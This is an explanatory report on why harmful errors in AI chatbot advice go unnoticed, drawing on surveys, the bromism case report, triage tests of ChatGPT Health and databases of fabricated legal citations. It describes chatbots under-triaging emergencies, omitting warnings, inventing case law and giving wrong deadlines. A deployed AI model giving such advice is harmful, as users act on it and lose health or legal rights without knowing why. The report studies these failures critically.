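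In one safety report, a user asked ChatGPT for help with a bug, and it suggested switching off CORS protections across an entire website without mentioning the danger. CORS is a set of browser rules that helps stop malicious sites from stealing data. The person who posted the report knew what CORS was for. Someone who didn't know could have made the change, seen the bug disappear and had no reason to report anything.

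Lay users sometimes notice subtle problems. A user with ADHD wrote that chatbots never questioned the user's own belief that they could not do something, and simply helped them work around it. Other reports are trivial, such as a complaint that there was no convenient way to open the Gemini app.

The sample favours people who know about AI, because 31 of the 51 forums were devoted to AI or to a particular chatbot. Li and colleagues also gathered top-ranking posts, generally those that other readers had voted up. To be included, a hidden error therefore had to make sense to those readers as well as to the person who posted it. The percentages describe what people on these forums discuss, not how common each kind of failure is.

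### Asking users directly

Surveys do not depend on users choosing to complain, because pollsters ask everyone in the sample. In July 2026 the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 UK adults for Uswitch, a price-comparison service. Of the 837 who had used AI for advice, 23% said a chatbot had at some point given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem", 64% said this had not happened, and 13% were not sure. Among those who said yes, 30% mentioned embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship.

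Uswitch's headline figure of more than five million Britons harmed by wrong advice is based on about 190 people, and its estimate that 1.3 million lost money is based on about 48 of them. The question covers anything that has "ever" happened, so it gives no rate per year or per conversation. Uswitch published the wording and the number of people who answered, which makes these limits easy to see.

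The words "turned out" restrict the answers to errors that people had discovered. A man who followed advice to take the wrong dose and blamed his tiredness on age would answer no, as would everyone whose advice was sound. Counting every unsure respondent as having had a problem would raise the total only to 36%, and would still leave him out. Surveying more people would not help, because people like him do not know the advice was wrong.

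The figure may also be too high. Respondents judged for themselves whether the advice was wrong and whether it caused the problem, and nobody checked their judgments. An investor can lose money on a reasonable recommendation, and a couple who quarrelled over a chatbot's advice might have separated anyway. Good advice can also cause a health scare, as when a chatbot rightly recommends a test that comes back clear. The 23% shows that many users believe wrong advice has hurt them, but it cannot be used to estimate how many it did hurt, because there are errors in both directions and neither has been estimated.

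### Finding errors without an expert user

Non-experts often learn of an error from its consequences. A patient can notice a rash without knowing pharmacology, and a traveller who misses a train knows that the departure time was wrong. Suppose the patients in the first example recognise 50 of their 1,000 errors at once and another 200 later, when something goes wrong. If they trace 80 of those 200 to the chatbot and report a tenth of all the errors they have traced, including the first 50, they file 13 reports instead of the five they would file from the first 50 alone.

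That is a real gain, though it falls far short of the programmers' 60. The gain is largest when the consequence comes quickly and has one obvious cause. It is much smaller when the consequence looks like ordinary bad luck, such as an illness that gets worse after the patient delayed seeing a doctor on a chatbot's advice.

Experts may not report important errors, even when they recognise them. A programmer who spots a mistake can correct it and carry on, and the Google developers described earlier hardly ever rated a reply. Someone injured by bad advice has more reason to complain. If programmers reported one in 200 of the errors they recognised, and patients still reported one in ten, the programmers would file three reports and the patients five. So the selection effect does not guarantee that the more competent group reports more. A group can report only the errors it recognises, but it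 may report few of them. There is still no reason to trust the totals, because they depend on how likely users are to recognise an error and how likely they are to report it. Both probabilities are unknown, and they can favour different groups.

A second opinion can make up for a user's lack of knowledge, if the user seeks one. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 78% of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional, though 62% were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy. In the Uswitch survey, 43% of all adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 18% of all adults had acted on such advice without checking it with anyone.

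People who compare an AI's answer with their physician's seem to handle disagreement sensibly. Patients in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* seldom found that the two disagreed. When the two did disagree, most patients asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer or saw another physician, and few sided with the AI. A doctor who corrects an AI's error may well prevent the harm, but the AI provider is unlikely to hear of it. People who doubt an answer are probably the most likely to have it checked, so the most convincing errors may be the least likely to get a second opinion.

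A provider can run an answer-checking program on every conversation, whether or not the user doubts the answer. Its success depends on which errors the checking model can recognise, and small tests have had mixed results. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts that people had extracted from published sources, then asked a model to review it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed swaps of whole rows and columns. It sometimes cited page numbers for text that did not come from the source.

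Other models raise false alarms. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on 15 correct database queries. One model called 47% of them defective, another 33% and a third 7%, while the other two called none defective. These rates are very rough because there were only 15 queries, and newer models have surpassed all five.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most answers are right. If 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 7% of the correct ones, it will flag 400 real errors and 665 correct answers. A provider can have people review the flagged answers, but users who see that many false warnings may learn to ignore the warnings.

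Checkers will improve, but they may miss the same errors as the chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models tend to miss errors they could not have fixed unaided. A provider that relied on checkers would then mainly record errors that models can recognise, just as complaints reflect errors that users can recognise. To estimate how many errors both users and checkers miss, the provider would need specialists to read a random sample of answers, including unflagged ones. A pharmacist who read 500 randomly chosen answers about medicines could estimate how many errors patients fail to recognise, though she would also miss any error that depended on something the patient had not typed.

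## Wrong medical advice that is acted on later

Some medical errors depend on a fact that the patient never typed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) presents four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague message and mentions the worrying details only later. One opens with "leg sore maybe pulled it". In later messages, the patient mentions swelling in one calf after a long journey and use of hormonal contraception, which together suggest a possible blood clot. The researchers sent the scripts to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three included advice for a strained muscle in their first reply, before asking anything about the risk of a clot.

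### How the cause gets lost

Suppose a real woman sends that opening message and then closes the chat. She leaves out the journey and the contraceptive pill because she does not know they matter. The provider's log shows a minor complaint and a sensible reply, so even a doctor who read it might find nothing wrong.

A user who is given a plausible cause has little reason to look for another. The reply may also include the right question, but too far down for the user to reach it. Hua and colleagues show this with a real ChatGPT reply to someone who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply began with advice about fluids and bland food, then listed danger signs, and the question about major medical conditions came only at the end. A person with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection and was too ill to read that far would have come away with advice for an upset stomach.

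The woman decides to wait, which leaves no trace. Someone who takes a new supplement at least has a bottle in the cupboard. Stopping a prescribed medicine falls in between, since a pharmacy may notice an uncollected refill.

Ten days later, part of the clot reaches her lungs and she goes to hospital, short of breath. By now she may have forgotten the chat. Long journeys and hormonal contraception are well-known risk factors for clots, so her illness can also be fully explained without the chat.

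The emergency doctor asks about symptoms, medicines and travel. If he asks why she waited, she can fully and honestly answer "I thought I'd pulled a muscle" without mentioning the AI. The hospital records a late arrival, and the AI provider never hears about her. Seeing a clinician is therefore not enough to reveal the link between the AI's advice and the delay. Most respondents to the rare-disease survey had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional, though most people with a rare disease presumably have a doctor.

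### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a case in which the link between an AI's advice and the later harm was discovered. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he mentioned no medicines or supplements.

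The patient had been eating sodium bromide for three months. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride instead. He bought the sodium bromide online, and later told his doctors that he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride.

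Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can produce psychosis, skin problems and poor coordination. Bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. The US Food and Drug Administration ended the use of bromide in these medicines between 1975 and 1989, and cases are now rare.

An odd blood test gave the doctors their clue. They calculated the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels:

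141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive, and a result so far below zero suggests that one of the measurements is wrong. The hospital's chloride test also responds to bromide, so the bromide in his blood had registered as extra chloride. After ruling out other explanations with the help of poison-control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromism was the most likely cause. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

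Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors detained him and gave him an antipsychotic drug. He told them about the salt experiment and ChatGPT only as he recovered. The doctors had already recognised the poisoning, but they could link it to a chatbot only because he got well enough to explain. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after discharge.

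Eichenberger and colleagues never had access to the conversation. They infer from the dates that the patient used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they do not know how he worded his question or whether he mentioned food. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This test could not establish what the patient was told, because replies vary and depend on what the user has typed before.

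This shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not that the man received it. The doctors suspect that what he read was about another use, such as cleaning. If so, the statement about bromide may have been true, and ChatGPT failed by not asking what he planned to do with it or not warning him against eating it.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition and that users should not rely on them as a sole source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* notes that the company also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt might have stopped this man before he bought the bromide, but OpenAI's response did not address the missing conversation, and prompts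 would not help a hospital trace the next case.

### What case reports can show

A case report can show that a particular route to injury is possible, how long the injury took to appear, and what revealed it, but not how often such injuries happen. It is also weak evidence of cause. By his account, the man had already decided to cut out chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, and he might have found bromide through a search engine instead.

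Doctors also tend to write up unusual cases. They are more likely to publish a report of a forgotten type of poisoning with an impossible-looking blood test than one of a woman who waited ten days with a clot. Published cases therefore probably over-represent strange substances and sudden psychosis, and under-represent ordinary illnesses treated too late.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They acknowledge that it is unclear how many such cases are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse. This is hard to determine for any single patient because nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the chatbot.

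On a blog run by Johns Hopkins Medicine, a trainee doctor describes a patient who asked a chatbot about a mildly abnormal test result and got a dramatic recommendation. The patient brought the recommendation to the clinic, where the doctor could put the result in context. The chatbot's role was clear from the start because its advice had prompted the visit.

Doctors are more likely to hear about a chatbot from people it alarmed, who tend to visit a clinic, than from people it reassured, who tend to stay home. Doctors who judge chatbots by the patients they see may therefore think needless alarm is the main problem, even if false reassurance does more harm.

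### How many people ask, and how many stop there

Case reports don't show how many people use chatbots for medical advice, but surveys give a partial estimate. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites both figures, which together imply that about 13% of US adults consulted a chatbot with that decision in mind.

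Those percentages do not measure how many people then stayed at home. The Uswitch survey comes closer, with 18% of UK adults having acted on chatbot advice without checking it, but it covered personal advice in general. Staying at home is often the right decision, so even an exact count of people who saw no clinician would not show how many were harmed.

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If one in 100,000 of them acted on a harmful answer in a given week, that would be 2,300 people, far more than doctors could write up individually.

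### The test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers can test a chatbot's medical advice without waiting for injuries by giving it invented patients whose correct treatment they already know. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues were testing how well it judged urgency, a task known as triage (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

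The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then varied four details in each of the 60 resulting vignettes: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The 16 combinations gave 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and the results below come from the other half, which had only one correct level.

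| Correct advice | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It over-triaged about 65% of the cases that people could safely manage at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

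The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses. The chatbot under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin, in 5 of 32. For stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, it recommended the emergency department in all 128 cases. The researchers conclude that it recognises textbook emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

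Patients would have found it hard to fault the AI triage system's explanations. In one asthma response, the system identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the system struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". Users are also least likely to question the answer in those situations.

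In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 changes that followed such reassurance stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

### The dispute over the test format

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, that it welcomed independent research and continuously updates the model, but that *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. This objection has some force. According to the paper's supplement, the prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so performance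 in ordinary use is unlikely to be better.

In March 2026 a group based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney published a paper arguing that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The group tested five leading models on scenarios it had written itself. On the asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they could answer in their own words.

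The group then repeated the work with the original 60 vignettes and six models, and the advantage of free answers disappeared. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report both rounds in the more cautiously titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and withdraw the general claim that natural conversation rescues performance. Their results for the four emergency vignettes that produced the 52% figure were as follows.

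| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

The free answers were mostly reasonable, so the 50% figure for them is weaker confirmation of the original study than it appears. When ketoacidosis was described by symptoms only, the models typically urged the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be checked. The models that graded the answers scored the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two such replies found the advice appropriate and safe. The clinician also disagreed with the original study's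 judgment that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

So the 52% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients in an emergency. Even the number of failures depends on which doctors set the standard. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they have not shown that it is safe. They suggest comparing their results with its answers to the plainest version of each emergency vignette, where it under-triaged one in four. That comparison is probably too favorable to ChatGPT Health, which sent only the plainest of the 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma vignette to the emergency department.

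Conditional advice also leaves the last step to the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of the free answers made emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A telephone nurse might work the same way but would wait for the answer. A patient who reads "be seen today" and stops reading before the condition may book an afternoon appointment instead of seeking emergency care. Neither study observed what a patient did next.

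### Tests of newer models

Later tests found lower rates of missed emergencies, though none of them repeated the original test on ChatGPT Health. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Lung specialists marked the free-text answers against a standard fixed in advance, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-risk questions, so these rates do not show how often ordinary users encounter such errors.

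Each chatbot was asked every question twice, in separate chats. The two answers received the same clinical verdict for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and about 85% with Grok 4.1. A doctor who repeats a patient's question to find out what the patient read may therefore get a safe answer even if the patient got a dangerous one.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies (23 of 415). About 97% of all their errors were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 under-triaged emergencies, so users could not have spotted these errors by looking for signs of doubt.

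Those chatbots received every relevant fact in a single message, typically over 500 words long. Few people in a crisis write such messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues propose testing chatbots that have to ask for the facts, and *CARE-BENCH* does something close to this by revealing a patient's story in stages. Hua, Na and Ayubcha gave 11 models cases in which the correct response was to ask for more information. The models did so 19% of the time, or 33.5% when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next. Their most common error was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor.

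These percentages may understate how often models ask questions, because Hua, Na and Ayubcha limited the length of replies and put each reply that mixed advice with questions into only one category. An error here is also milder than a missed emergency, since an unnecessary visit to a doctor usually does no harm. But a patient who accepts the advice may never mention the detail that would have changed it.

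Developers may be able to reduce this problem by instructing models to ask a few urgent questions first. Hua and colleagues tested this instruction on three models. Across the four scripts with vague openings, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 first replies without the instruction and in none with it. Each script ran only once per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One script follows a vomiting patient with diabetes. Even with the instruction, only one model began by asking this patient about long-term illness or medicines, the question that would have uncovered the diabetes.

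### Why missing warnings are harder to notice

An omitted warning can be harder to notice than a false statement. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose, the patient or a pharmacist may notice that it differs from the dose on the packet. If the chatbot leaves out a warning, everything on the screen can be true, and the reader has to already know about the warning to notice that it is missing.

The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial describes a study in which four major chatbots left out emergency precautions for miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A woman who reads accurate advice about rest after a miscarriage has no reason to suspect that the answer is missing a warning about when bleeding becomes an emergency.

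The right warning depends on the person. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most people with sore legs but risky for someone who takes blood thinners. A reviewer who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of reader received it.

Automatic checkers can also miss omissions. A program that compares each sentence of an answer with a medical reference can flag a wrong sentence, but it needs a separate list of required content to flag a missing one. Xiao and colleagues made such a list for each of their 150 questions by having five clinicians agree beforehand on the essential points and danger signs that an answer had to include. This is probably the most reliable way to count omissions, but it is slow.

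Researchers can also find an omission by comparing many answers to nearly the same question. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide. Each user would have seen only one response, and those who saw no banner could not have known that anything was missing.

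Omissions are also harder to trace afterwards than false statements. If a patient falls ill and rereads the conversation, neither she nor her doctor will find a false sentence in it. She may conclude that she was unlucky, and she has no wrong answer to report.

Adding more warnings to every answer would create another problem, because users might not be able to tell which ones apply to them. In *CARE-BENCH*, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 replied with a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance, several harmless explanations and advice about sitting down. The questions that would have shown which of these applied came at the end.

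## Wrong legal advice that surfaces after a deadline or a ruling

When someone files a written argument in court, the opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases it cites, and the judge may too. If a case does not exist, the judge can say so in a public decision. An AI error in a court filing can therefore leave a dated record, which a delayed diagnosis almost never does.

Most legal questions never reach a court. People ask chatbots whether a landlord can raise the rent, whether they qualify for a benefit, what a clause in a contract means, or how long they have to file a claim. Usually nobody checks the answers, and a person who gets a wrong answer may find out only after losing the right they asked about.

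### How invented citations come to light

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. A New York judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

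Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion, and does not claim to cover every fake citation. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), which puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. The total was about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

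Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). People without lawyers bring only about 17% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, so they seem to make these errors, or get caught making them, more often than lawyers. The comparison is rough because including prisoners, who often file without lawyers, would raise the 17%, and because the database also covers state courts.

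Tracing the error to a particular AI system usually fails even here. Of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, only 117 name a tool.

### What the database's growth measures

*In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that its list of decisions is incomplete because many fabrications go unnoticed, judges do not mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

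The total can therefore grow because more people use AI, because judges have learned to look for its errors, or because Charlotin searches better. More people certainly use it. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that two doctoral students examined 1,600 federal complaints and found AI-generated text in virtually none from before late 2022 but in 18% of those from early 2026. Judges are also more alert, and Charlotin has built a program that checks citations automatically.

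The number of cases also depends on what the collector counts. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that an Australian research centre's database contains 295 Australian cases, 81% of them involving people without lawyers. A few months earlier, Charlotin's list had 74 Australian cases, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Some of the difference comes from the later date, but the centre also counts irrelevant citations of real law and inaccurate witness statements.

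The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which is plausible, but part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If they cover the whole database, Charlotin added roughly 230 older decisions during 2026, and he will probably find more from the recent quarters too.

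The mix of errors in the database also reflects how easy each kind is to prove. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can discover an invented case by searching for it, but a real case cited for something it does not say passes the same search, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains. Out-of-date law is rarer still in the database. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports about 1,500 instances of invented case law, just over 30 of outdated advice and just over 15 of repealed laws.

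*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court said in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If models stop inventing cases but still misstate rules, the database will shrink faster than the number of errors, because courts, like users, can report only errors they recognise.

### How accurate legal answers are

Results from tests of legal accuracy vary widely by task. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which chatbots gave false information about US federal cases at rates from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Those models are long out of date. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that reported error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised research tools, which look up legal documents before answering. Looking up sources helps, but lawyers using these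 tools still had to check the results.

In more recent tests, models often cited statutes more accurately than court decisions. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and court decision that several models cited in essay answers. About 67% of the references to court decisions were invented or misquoted, compared with 15% of the references to statutes. OpenAI's o3 did worse than the other models.

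Good writing can hide legal errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models took the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. In the written test, all of them scored zero for their use of legal provisions, though the examiners praised their style and language. The models sometimes cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to unrelated points.

Models do much better on some short questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a blinded study in which 16 US law professors preferred short answers from models to those from human peers. The raters knew the subject, so this is good evidence that models can answer a well-framed question.

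People without legal training often frame their questions poorly. They may leave out a decisive fact or misunderstand their own position, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that the most likely result is an answer based on the user's mistake. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into scripted conversations and ran them on 23 chatbot models released since 2023. An automatic classifier judged that 58.4% of the 26,910 replies gave legal advice of the kind that US courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models gave such advice more often and referred users to lawyers less often.

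Four lawyers then read ten conversations each, on immigration, home repossession or personal injury. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. The chatbots' failure to ask for essential facts troubled them more than invented citations did. Escher and colleagues had written the user's messages in advance, so a chatbot that asked a question would not have received a proper answer. The 58.4% measures how often the chatbots gave advice, not how often the advice was wrong.

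### Whether lay readers prefer machine-written advice

In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people would act on legal advice from a lawyer and from ChatGPT. They had both answer 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, which they had modelled on real posts to an online forum. A hundred UK residents rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

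Participants who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A new group of 78 participants also rated ChatGPT's advice higher (7.08 against 6.82). Both differences were small, and participants who knew the source rated the two about equally. Another 110 people were asked to tell the two kinds of text apart and did better than chance. The ratings measure confidence in imaginary situations, where a wrong choice had no consequences for the participants.

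One pair of answers shows how such confidence could cause unnoticed harm. A homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and consulting a professional. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, though stricter rules may apply to listed buildings and in conservation areas or national parks. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner not subject to stricter rules who followed ChatGPT's advice could put up a timber fence and never learn that the metal one had been allowed.

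Another question gave a garbled name for the law behind a traffic ticket. ChatGPT repeated the name and explained the supposed offence. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to and based the advice on that.

Trust makes errors like these harder to correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on general information searches, found that when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, participants who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right one.

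### A tenant with the wrong time limit

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example of a bad answer about a deadline. A tenant writes that her landlord will not repair the heating, and the model replies that tenants generally have 30 days to file a housing claim, without naming a place, statute or court. A better reply would ask where she lives and when she gave notice before stating any deadline.

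Suppose a real tenant gets the 30-day answer, but the law where she lives allows only 21 days from the landlord's refusal. The dates in the table are invented.

| Date | What happens | Who could discover the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The landlord refuses to repair the heating | Nobody, as she has not asked yet |
| 3 March | The chatbot tells her she has 30 days | Anyone who knows the local rule and sees the answer |
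| 22 March | The real time limit expires | The same people, but too late to save the claim |
| 28 March | She files the claim | A tribunal clerk who checks the dates |
| 20 April | The landlord's lawyer objects that the claim is late | The tenant herself |
| 12 May | The tribunal dismisses the claim | Anyone who reads the ruling and knows about the chat |

For 19 days, a correction would have saved the claim. A housing adviser could have corrected the error, but the tenant thought she already knew the deadline, so she had no reason to see one. The provider had a record of the conversation but could not tell that the answer was wrong without knowing where she lived. She recognised the error on 20 April, 48 days after receiving the answer.

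The landlord's lawyer has good reason to notice that the tenant's claim is late but none to ask why. The ruling will record that she filed six days late, but it will mention the chatbot only if she brings it up, perhaps when asking the tribunal to excuse the delay. Her claim form contains no invented cases, so a search for fake citations would not find it.

An investigator would need a dated copy of the conversation, the claim form and the ruling to link the tenant's loss to the chatbot. If she has deleted the chat and the provider no longer keeps it, her memory is the only evidence that the chatbot played a part. Even with the chat, the investigator would want to know which model answered and whether she had mentioned where she lived.

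An error in the other direction is harder to discover. Suppose the local time limit is a year and the tenant asks on the fortieth day. Given the 30-day answer, she concludes that she is too late and gives up. Because she files no claim, no opponent objects and no court issues a ruling that could reveal the error. An adviser could still correct it for nearly 11 months, but only if she happened to mention the problem. After that the right lapses, and she may go on believing that she lost it months earlier.

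Some tribunals can excuse a late claim, but some losses cannot be reversed. Escher and colleagues give the example of a missed deadline in proceedings to remove someone from the United States.

### Losing in court, and the suit against OpenAI

Some people learn that a chatbot gave them bad legal advice only when a judge rules against them. Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal court in New Jersey, told Law360 that filings written with AI often contain sophisticated arguments but overlook basic points, such as whether the deadline for filing the claim has passed. Another federal judge said that some plaintiffs' AI-written replies explain why she should dismiss the case.

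In Australia, the Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee, Sadnan Khan, to pay A$1,230 in costs over an unfair dismissal claim. It found that he had relied on AI-generated arguments when he should have realised that the claim was bound to fail. The commission recorded his reliance on AI, but a court that simply dismisses a hopeless claim may not record why the claimant expected it to succeed.

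The chatbot user's opponent filed the best-known lawsuit about such reliance. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue again. About a year later she wanted to reopen the case. According to Nippon's account in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final, and she turned to ChatGPT. Nippon says she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon says she also used it to bring a new lawsuit.

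In a complaint filed in March 2026, Nippon (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. These are allegations, and Dela Torre might have pursued the case without ChatGPT. Nippon could connect its losses to a chatbot because it had received the filings. An insurer whose customer wrongly accepts a low settlement on a chatbot's advice has no losses to sue over.

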